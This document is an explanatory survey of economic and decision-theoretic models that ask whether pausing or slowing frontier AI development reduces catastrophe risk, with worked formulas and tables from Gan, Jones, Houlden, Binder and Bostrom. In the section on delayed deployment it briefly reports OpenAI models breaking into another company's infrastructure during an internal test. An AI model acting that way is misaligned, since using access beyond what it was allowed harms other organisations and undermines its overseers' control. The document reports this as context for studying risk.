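# Whether delaying frontier AI lowers catastrophe risk in quantitative models

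## How a delay enters a model of catastrophe risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the work of building their successors. Many researchers think this work could end in catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Economists, philosophers and forecasters have tried to calculate whether delaying the work would make catastrophe less likely. They usually compute the probability of catastrophe under two timetables for AI development, one with the delay and one without. They disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect, largely because they make different assumptions about what happens in the extra time.

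In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability. Anthropic's rival OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a training pause at Anthropic too.

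### Hazard rates and probabilities

Environmental economists often describe a possible catastrophe by its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens at a given moment, if it has not happened already. Several models of AI risk adopt this measure. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a monthly hazard rate for an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

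Hazards add up over time. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives a cumulative hazard, written H, of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly lower than 12 percent, because each month's 1 percent applies only if the world has come through the months before it. Multiplying the chances of survival over very short intervals gives e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is

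P = 1 − e^(−H).

With H = 0.12 this comes to about 11 percent. The conversion also works in reverse. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe leaves a one-in-four chance of survival, so e^(−H) = 1/4 and H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Gan takes the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where a group of AI forecasters offer it as an example rather than a measured value and say they are highly uncertain.

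Because this formula is curved, the apparent benefit of a given piece of safety research depends on the starting level of risk. Halving a cumulative hazard of 1.386 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 50 percent, while halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 lowers it from about 11 to about 6 percent. The first reduction is more than four times as large in percentage points, and 75 percent is the starting probability at which a halving removes the most. Anyone comparing two models' estimates of how much a year of delay lowers risk therefore needs to know the level of risk each modeler started from.

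The period over which a modeler adds up the hazard also matters. Suppose that all development stops for two years and then resumes exactly as before. The chance of an AI catastrophe before a fixed date, say 2035, falls because less of the dangerous work happens by then, but the chance that the work eventually ends in catastrophe may not change. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, however long that takes. A delay therefore counts as lowering risk only if it removes danger rather than postponing it.

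### State hazard, step hazard and background risk

A delay lengthens exposure to some dangers and does not affect others, so a modeler has to decide which dangers grow with time. Gan uses a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014 between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accrues for each month that AI of a given capability is in use, because each month gives the system more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, which some authors call transition risk, accrues with each advance to a more capable system, because developers who train a stronger model do not yet know its properties.

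Gan uses a mountain climb as an illustration. Each day high on the mountain exposes the climbers to storms, and each new stretch of rock exposes them to a fall. Resting on a ledge for a day adds a day of exposure to storms and leaves just as much rock to climb. Suppose the climbers are also carrying medicine to a village on the far side, where patients keep dying while the climbers rest. Those deaths correspond to background risk, the danger that continues while advanced AI is delayed. Depending on the model, this may include war, pandemics or ordinary death, and it counts against a delay only to the extent that advanced AI would have reduced it. Amodei, who expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later.

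In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines state and step hazard in one equation:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the most advanced system and v is the speed at which capability rises. The term h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research. Gan scales S so that adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to it halves the hazard rate at a given capability and speed.

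If development runs at half speed, the step hazard in any one month halves, but reaching the same level of capability takes twice as many months, so total step hazard is unchanged and total state hazard doubles. If development stops, v is zero and there is no step hazard during the pause, but state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability. In either case, the extra months reduce AI risk only if S grows. Knowledge gained early lowers the hazard at every later level of capability, if it still applies to the stronger systems.

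In an invented example, developers cover a certain stretch of capability in 12 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.10 for the whole stretch. Cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, and the probability of catastrophe is about 20 percent. If they take 24 months and learn nothing extra about safety, cumulative hazard rises to 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, and the probability to about 29 percent. If additional safety research halved both hazards from the start of the 24 months, cumulative hazard would be 0.17 and the probability about 16 percent. The two timetables carry equal risk when research cuts the hazards on the slower one by roughly 35 percent on average. Real research would produce results gradually, so it would reduce the hazards little in the earliest months.

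A modeler who counts background risk adds a separate monthly term, and research on AI safety does nothing to shrink it.

### Pause, slowdown and delayed deployment

Public argument about delay conflates several policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause, in which progress halts and later resumes, from pacing, which means choosing how fast development proceeds. Modeling delay requires a stricter version of this distinction, in which frontier capability does not advance during a pause and advances more slowly than it otherwise would during a slowdown.

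Amodei proposes a slowdown and says explicitly that pacing does not require companies to halt training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also proposes a slowdown, and its illustration cuts the share of a company's computing power used for capability research from 64 to 19 percent. Others want a full stop, including Lifland (2026), who favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei calls that course "infeasible and undesirable". For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models. This was not a pause in the modelers' sense, because the company continued smaller-scale runs and its decision did not bind other developers.

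Even a developer that completely halts capability research can use the freed computing power in different ways. Gan models two versions of such a pause. In one, the developer uses all of the freed computing power to serve customers, which is also the simplest option on the AI Futures Project's list. In the other, the developer uses it for safety research. The two pauses can add very different amounts of safety knowledge per month.

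In a delayed deployment, the developer has finished a system but holds it back from customers, as OpenAI did when it slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The delay reduces the part of state hazard that comes from public use. Staff can still run the system and train the next one, so step hazard can continue in full. Internal use also proved dangerous over the summer, when several OpenAI models broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, according to Fortune. OpenAI afterwards required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with access to tools, whether or not the run was part of training. A risk model with a single variable for whether AI is in use cannot separate internal from public use, and an estimate of what a pause achieves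 does not apply to a delayed release.

### Lower risk and a worthwhile delay

Whether a delay lowers the probability of catastrophe is a question about hazards. Whether the delay is worth having also depends on what people give up for it and on how bad the catastrophe would be. In the simplest version, a delay that lowers the probability by ΔP is worthwhile if

ΔP × L > C,

where L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is the cost of waiting. Suppose that a year's delay lowers the probability from 20 to 19 percent. It then passes the test only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as going a year without the benefits of advanced AI. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will find that condition easy to meet. Someone who counts only people alive today, many of whom would die of old age or disease while waiting, may not. The two can agree on every hazard in the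 model and still reach opposite verdicts.

Some modelers do not weigh catastrophe risk against the benefits lost to a delay. Gan reports the probability of catastrophe and the value of the services that customers lose, but does not convert them to a common unit. Readers are left to weigh the two themselves, and the results alone cannot show that a given pause is a good idea.

Even when a delay lowers risk, another policy might do so with less sacrifice. One of the rules that Gan studies moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged. This builds safety knowledge without postponing any milestone. A pause may therefore be better compared with this kind of policy than with full speed and no policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the related argument that risk depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies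 govern them. He rejects the idea that AI development has a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice.

Delay might also be valuable even if it left the probability of extinction or lost control unchanged. Amodei wants extra time partly so that the public can deliberate about how to use AI, and he lists economic disruption among the technology's serious risks. A model that counts only catastrophe gives no weight to any benefits of delay in these areas.

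### The inputs that differ from model to model

One input is the progress of safety research during the delay. The key number in Gan's analysis of a single developer is the safety yield, the safety knowledge that a month of research adds. Gan notes that no one has measured it in units of hazard. The yield may also change over time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because systems then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior; he compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He regards current systems as far more informative. If he is right, a month of delay adds more safety knowledge now than it did then, and the effect of a pause depends on its date as well as its length. Researchers also have to ask how much of what they learn from today's systems will hold for later ones.

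A delay can also let resources build up unused while capability stands still. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the total stock of chips grew at that rate through a one-year pause, developers would end the pause with four times as much computing power as they had at the start. Modelers call this buildup a compute overhang. Improvements in methods can also accumulate, creating an algorithmic overhang. The AI Futures Project warns that under a ban on frontier training, people would keep making existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data in advance for later use. An overhang's effect on risk depends on how developers use it when the pause ends, since they can use extra chips to speed up capability research or to do more safety work.

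Models also differ in how danger depends on time and speed. Gan's equation assumes that an advance carries the same total step hazard whether it takes a month or a year. A modeler might reasonably suppose instead that haste makes each advance more dangerous, for instance because developers skip tests. Modelers must also choose how state hazard changes with capability. If it climbs steeply, a month of waiting near the end of development adds far more exposure than a month at the beginning, though the later month may also give safety researchers the best systems to study.

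The remaining input is what competitors do. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops while others continue, so a model of only the developer that stopped leaves out the hazard from its rivals. How much time the leader has depends on the follower's catch-up time, which is how long the rival behind it needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Followers advance partly through their own research and partly by learning from the leader's discoveries, so they may also slow down when the leader stops. In a mutual pause, every competitor stops, and each needs a way to find out whether the others have secretly started again.

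## Jones's growth model, in which waiting buys no safety, and Houlden's extension

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction, and when it should stop. He judges the AI as economists often judge dangerous technologies, by how much danger its benefits are worth. Extinction is the only catastrophe in his model. The equations and figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

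### How long to run the AI

An imaginary planner, acting for the whole population, chooses the number of years T for which to run the AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a constant hazard rate of δ per year. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The planner picks T to maximize

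e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ.

Here u is utility, the well-being a person gets each year from a given level of consumption, with extinction counted as zero, and N is the population. The planner marks down future well-being at the discount rate ρ, and dividing a constant yearly flow by ρ gives its present value.

One more year of use brings growth of g and a probability δ of losing everything. The planner stops at the level of consumption c* where the two balance:

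v(c*) = g/δ.

The function v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. This value rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional consumption. The condition does not depend on N or ρ.

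Suppose that g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent, and utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then g/δ is 10, and consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to raise v from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, and the probability of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

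The result is just as sensitive to the shape of utility. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. With γ = 2 and δ back at 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent risk.

### Why a later start is no safer

Jones's model has no start date for AI, so growth and risk both begin as soon as the planner chooses T. If the planner instead waits ten years at today's consumption and then runs the same AI for the same 40 years, the cumulative hazard is still 40 × 0.01 = 0.40. The probability of extinction is therefore still 33 percent, and waiting only postpones the danger.

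A shorter run does reduce the danger. In this example, stopping after 20 years lowers the probability of extinction to 18 percent, which avoids nearly half of the risk at the optimum. Consumption then grows about sevenfold instead of 55-fold, but expected welfare in the model is only about 2 percent lower than at the optimum.

The planner should start using the AI at once or never, because waiting delays the gains without reducing the risk. The 40-year run raises expected welfare by about 12 percent compared with never using the AI. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a ten-year wait reduces the present value of that gain by 18 percent. If the run is not worth its risk today, as when δ is 2 percent, it will not be worth it in ten years either.

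This conclusion depends on δ being constant. The fortieth year of use is as dangerous as the first, despite 39 years of experience with the AI, and a decade of research before use begins would not lower the risk. Slowing down does not help either. If a slowdown halves both growth and annual risk, g/δ stays at 10 and the planner accepts the same 33 percent total risk, spread over 80 years. If it halves growth but not annual risk, as a pure state hazard would imply, g/δ falls to 5 and the AI is no longer worth using.

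Jones also considers a single decision whether to adopt AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and growth rising from 2 to 10 percent, the planner adopts the AI if the risk is below 4.9 percent. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the cutoff rises to 29 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the planner therefore adopts the AI only if it also halves the death rate. Otherwise the planner never adopts it, because the risk in the model doesn't fall over time.

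Jones acknowledges that his model omits any safety gained by waiting. He writes that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered, and that his calculations apply once no further reduction is possible. On that reading, the model describes the decision at the end of a pause and cannot determine how long the pause should be. If the risk is below the cutoff, the model shows only that adopting the AI is better than never adopting it, and waiting another year might be even better.

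### Houlden's safety progress

In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden lets the risk fall during a pause. He also has the economy grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off, rather than stop growing as in Jones's first model, and spreads the AI's risk over time. With 10 percent growth under AI, a 1 percent annual risk and nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 to 15 years, because the AI now adds only 8 percentage points to growth and extinction would destroy a future that was going to be richer anyway.

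For the pause itself, Houlden assumes that the annual risk declines exponentially with the pause's length. In symbols,

δ(P) = δ₀ × e^(−λP),

where P is the length of the pause in years and λ is the rate of safety progress. At a λ of 10 percent, a five-year pause lowers the annual risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. Houlden also tries 20 percent. Both rates are assumptions, and the formula has no floor, so a long enough pause removes almost all of the danger. He warns that merely pausing is unlikely to make AI safer and that investment in safety research should accompany it. The formula leaves that investment implicit in λ.

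Putting this decline into Jones's first model gives a simple test of whether to begin a pause:

λ × δT > ρ × G.

The left side is the proportional gain in expected welfare from a year of safety progress, which cuts the run's cumulative hazard δT by a fraction λ. On the right, G is the share of expected welfare that the planner would lose by never using the AI, and ρG is the loss from receiving that benefit a year late. With Jones's constant risk, λ is zero, so no pause satisfies the inequality.

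In the 40-year example, δT is 0.40 and G is about 0.105. At a 2 percent discount rate, a pause is worthwhile if safety progress exceeds about 0.5 percent a year, far below either of Houlden's rates. The threshold is so low because the planner loses little by waiting. The gamble the planner accepts carries a one-in-three chance of extinction and raises expected welfare by only 12 percent.

Houlden's own calculations were less favorable to pausing. He examined a six-month pause before an AI that raises growth to 30 percent. The pause lowered the annual risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. It increased welfare only when utility was close to logarithmic and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. The best case added 3.27 percent to the discounted value of the future, and losses in other cases reached about 0.4 percent. When he let the planner choose the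 pause's length, he concluded that the planner would pause only if safety progress was fast and either returns to consumption diminished slowly or the discount rate was low.

That last conclusion was too strict. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code for the optimal pause length had settled on local optima instead of better solutions. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases. He does not mention the six-month results in the correction, but they also look strict compared with the simple test. With 30 percent growth, γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, the test requires safety progress of about 3 percent a year, while even Houlden's smaller reduction amounts to about 10 percent a year. His model is more detailed, so the mismatch does not prove a second error, but someone should recheck the six-month losses before relying on them.

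### A worthwhile pause can raise total risk

Houlden observes that after a pause the planner always chooses to run the AI for longer, because each year of use has become safer. The table uses Jones's stopping rule to show how large this response can be, assuming 10 percent growth, logarithmic utility and, where there is safety progress, a λ of 10 percent.

| Policy | Annual risk during use | Years of use | Probability of extinction |
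|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| Start ten years later, no safety progress | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| Start now, stop early | 1% | 20 | 18% |
| Five-year pause with safety progress, same run | 0.61% | 40 | 22% |
| Five-year pause with safety progress, planner chooses the run again | 0.61% | 105 | 47% |

After the five-year pause, g/δ is about 16.5 instead of 10, so the planner keeps using the AI until a year of life is worth 16.5 years of consumption. The pause raises both expected welfare and the probability of extinction. The response is milder with γ = 2, where the same pause raises the accepted risk from 4.4 to 5.4 percent. Real governments and companies may not behave like this planner, but any prediction that a pause will lower total risk also depends on how people will use a safer AI.

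### Spending, time and later models

Jones returned to AI risk in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. This time he takes the development of AI as given and lets people pay to make it safer. A one-time extinction risk strikes at the end of a period of, say, ten years, and its size depends on x, the amount each person spends on reducing it:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

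In the baseline, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1 percent, and money can remove half of it (φ = 0.5). The effectiveness of spending (α) is such that spending equal to one year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The remaining risk is 0.78 percent if the danger is five years away and 0.62 percent if it is 20 years away.

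More time therefore helps only because it allows more total spending, about 0.8 years' worth of GDP over five years, 1.6 over ten and 2.0 over 20. The same total leaves the same risk however quickly people spend it, and if they spend nothing, the risk is 1 percent after 20 years, just as it is after five. Safety research may not work that way, since researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. To the extent that money cannot speed up such a sequence, the formula understates how much a delay could reduce risk.

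Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider dangers that depend on the time since an AI takeover, including scenarios in which extinction comes later because a background risk builds up or because a misaligned AI gains new information or a new capability. They expect a takeover to be irreversible, so people would have to solve the alignment problem beforehand, and they find that large investments in alignment are justified even if the probability of extinction is low. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, ties the risk directly to the launch date and assumes that it declines gradually as safety work advances, whereas Gan makes safety depend on accumulated knowledge.

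## Binder's and Bostrom's models of when to launch

Damon Binder and Nick Bostrom each model when to launch an AI whose danger lies entirely in the launch, whereas the planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI that is equally dangerous in every year of use. In both launch models, the AI is a superintelligence, meaning it is far more capable than people, and humanity can choose when to switch it on. Either the launch goes well and the AI protects people from other dangers, or it causes human extinction, which is what catastrophe means in both models. As in Houlden's extension, safety research makes a later launch safer. The two models differ in what people lose by waiting.

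### Binder's rule

Binder published *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* in 2021. The cost of waiting in this model is background risk, because a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or somebody else's malicious AI might end humanity before the launch. Let b be the yearly hazard rate of extinction from such causes, and let q(t) be the probability that a launch in year t ends in extinction. Humanity succeeds only if it survives until year t and the launch then goes well. The probability of both is

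W(t) = e^(−bt) × [1 − q(t)].

Binder's only goal is to make W as large as possible. Suppose that safety work lowers the launch risk at a continuous rate r, so that q(t) = q₀e^(−rt). Another year of waiting then reduces the launch risk by about rq. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard b, but that exposure costs something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is b(1 − q). The gain and the loss are equal when rq = b(1 − q), which gives a launch risk of

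q* = b/(b + r).

Waiting raises humanity's chances only if the risk from launching is above q*; otherwise it lowers them. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, q* is about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

The table shows one case over time, in which the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The last two columns give the total probability of extinction from the launch and background causes combined.

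| Years of waiting | Risk of the launch | Total risk, background hazard 0.1% a year | Total risk, background hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 | 1% | 4% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 6% | 45% |

In the safer world, the best wait is about 30 years, and a wait would have to last more than 220 years to carry as much total risk as launching at once. In the more dangerous world, the best wait is about eight years, and any wait longer than about 19 years is worse than launching at once. Slow safety progress can make even the first year of waiting harmful. If the launch risk is 5 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, a year's delay removes 0.05 percentage points of launch risk and adds almost 0.1 points of background risk.

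If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, Binder's rule always leads to a launch eventually, however dangerous the AI. Such a hazard is certain to destroy humanity in the end, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. The argument is much weaker if people can reduce the background hazard by other means, such as better defenses against pandemics.

Binder also points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their country or ideals, than about humanity's. Their background hazard is higher because they can perish in events that humanity would survive. A government that puts its own hazard at 1 percent a year would launch once the risk fell to 9 percent, whereas humanity's threshold is 1 percent. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could backfire if it lowers the launch risk enough for a selfish actor to launch while the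 risk is still far above humanity's threshold. This effect is weaker if safety keeps improving anyway. A technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent would prompt this government to launch immediately, but without it the government would have launched about three years later at 9 percent. Publication does harm only if something would have stopped the government in the meantime.

### Bostrom's rule

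Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, a standard philosophers call person-affecting. An impersonal standard would also count everyone who might live in the future. On the person-affecting standard, the main harm from waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes, about 170,000 a day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

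Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. A launch with extinction risk x therefore lengthens expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

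Letting people choose the date gives much lower thresholds. In the appendix to his paper, a person's yearly hazard of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The launch risk P starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, so P(t) = p₀e^(−rt). Expected remaining life with a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is how long a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

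For someone who is still alive, postponing the launch by a year has three effects. The person gets another year of ordinary life. The launch becomes safer by rP, which is worth rP/m₁ years. But the person may also die during the year, with probability m₀, and so miss a launch worth (1 − P)/m₁ years. These effects cancel when

1 + rP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

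P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If p₀ is already below P*, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise the best wait is (1/r) × ln(p₀/P*). When m₁ is close to zero, the rule has the same form as Binder's, but it uses each person's chance of dying instead of humanity's chance of extinction. Bostrom's figure is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times Binder's 0.1 percent. With an initial launch risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 38 years and Bostrom's about nine.

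The next table applies Bostrom's rule to an initial risk of 50 percent. All the rates of safety progress are assumptions.

| Safety progress per year | Risk at which to launch (P*) | Best wait | Share of people who die waiting | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 700 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 20% | 774 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 21% | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 9% | 1,231 years |
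| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 4% | 1,330 years |

The optimal wait is longest, at a little under ten years, when safety improves by about 8 percent a year. Slower progress shortens the wait because each year reduces the risk less. At 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5 percent of people die that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of 1.25 points. Faster progress also shortens the wait, because little risk remains after a short time. At 90 percent a year, the launch risk falls to 1 percent after 20 months, so further waiting can lower it by at most one more percentage point.

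A higher initial risk lengthens the wait. At 10 percent progress, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk starts at 5 percent, wait eight months if it starts at 20 percent and wait almost 14 years if it starts at 80 percent. Raising the 1,400-year figure shortens the wait only slightly. Even with m₁ at zero, meaning that nobody dies after a successful launch, the wait in the 10 percent row falls only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because people who stand to gain an endless life also have more reason to make the launch safe. The formula therefore doesn't support one reader's objection that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million years, which would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Reducing the gain has a larger effect, doubling the wait to about 19 years if success adds only 20 years of life.

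The death rate before launch is a weaker part of the calculation. Bostrom's formula uses a constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, the actual toll is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent of the population. Most people alive today are not old, so most of the deaths implied by a 40-year life expectancy are decades away, but the formula counts many of them during the wait. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the wait at 50 percent progress rises from 3.9 to about 5.6 years, and immediate launch is no longer the best choice at 1 percent progress.

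In Bostrom's model, launching later always lowers the risk of extinction as long as safety research makes any progress, and none of these results implies that delay makes a catastrophe more likely. In the 5 percent row, waiting reduces the risk of extinction from 50 to 32 percent, and waiting another 20 years would reduce it to about 11 percent. Under Bostrom's rule, the extra 20 years are not worth it because too many people now alive would die during them. Someone who wanted only to minimize the risk of extinction from AI would wait for as long as progress continued.

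### Discounting and the quality of life

Bostrom next applies a discount rate to future years of life, then adds the possibility that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. He then lets each additional year add less value to a life that is already long, and takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. The table shows the best wait for an initial risk of 50 percent as he adds these changes one after another.

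| Version of the model | Progress 1% a year | Progress 10% a year | Progress 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting has such a large effect in the first column because it greatly reduces the value of the extra years. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, compared with about 18 for an ordinary remaining life. Even a successful launch would therefore less than double the value of the person's life, which is not enough to justify a 50 percent chance of death. If safety never improved, the person would refuse to launch at any risk above 44 percent, compared with 97 percent without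 discounting.

Doubling the quality of life after the launch makes launching more valuable again and brings the date forward. An impatient person now has a reason to launch sooner, since waiting postpones the better life. As the quality of that life grows without bound, the launch threshold approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate of safety progress. With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, that limit is about 34 percent. At those rates, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk of 50 percent, because waiting improves the odds of reaching it.

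The best launch date also varies from person to person. Under the basic rule, with a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, someone with ten years to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than his averages suggest, since sick and old people have less to lose and cannot wait for better odds. The argument reverses if a life is essentially complete at about 70, because the old then gain little from a launch and the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it today.

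### Pausing with the finished system

The discussion so far has assumed that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom doubts that it would, and his multiphase model divides the wait before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence, does not exist yet. Safety researchers can develop theory and study weaker systems, but they do not know which design will matter. Phase 2 begins when developers have a system they could deploy. Researchers can then test that system in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

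In his schedule for Phase 2, launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 percent for one year, 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. A pause of 1.3 years therefore removes about 48 percent of the risk that existed when the system became available. Five more years at 5 percent remove only another 12 percent of that original risk, while people continue to die at the same rate as before.

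Short pauses therefore do best in most of Bostrom's eight scenarios. If AGI were available today and safety progress in the third stage ran at 5 percent a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a launch risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent. If AGI instead arrives after 20 years in which safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best pause is only 3.6 months even if the launch risk today is 99 percent, because most of that risk is removed during those 20 years (Phase 1).

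The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. He chose this schedule for illustration, so the model is not independent evidence that the right pause lasts about a year. If the initial burst of progress lasted three years instead of 16 months, the best pause would often be about three years too. The more general result, that a month of pausing is worth most just after the real system becomes available, requires only that the burst occur. Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 has a similar basis.

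Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. In many scenarios it is best to reach AGI sooner than planned and spend part of the time saved on a pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety improves by 5 percent a year in the meantime. If developers complete Phase 1 at the normal pace and then pause for 1.3 years, the risk at launch is about 20 percent. If they could skip straight to AGI and pause for the same 1.3 years, the risk would be about 26 percent. The second plan is better in the model, despite the higher risk, because it avoids five years of deaths. Rushing Phase 1 would add further risk if it left developers with a worse system or less time to prepare for the pause, but the model includes neither effect.

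A change in the death rate during Phase 2 would alter the best length for the pause. If a medical breakthrough cut the death rate before launch to the level Bostrom expects after it, the best pause in the scenario with AGI available today and a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and to almost 15 years at 1.5 percent. He thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, because AI systems just short of AGI could spread biological weapons or help start a war, while new drugs need years of trials.

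### Safety tests

A pause can also reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this by assuming that nobody knows the launch risk when AGI becomes available. It is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

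By the first test, about two months into the pause if AGI is available today, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, the decision-maker's estimate falls to about 24 percent, because safer systems are more likely to pass. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64 percent. The decision-maker then chooses whether to launch or keep working, so the best launch date depends on the test results. In this scenario, the average delay is 1.4 years for a system whose risk started at 1 percent and 8.9 years for one that started at 99 percent.

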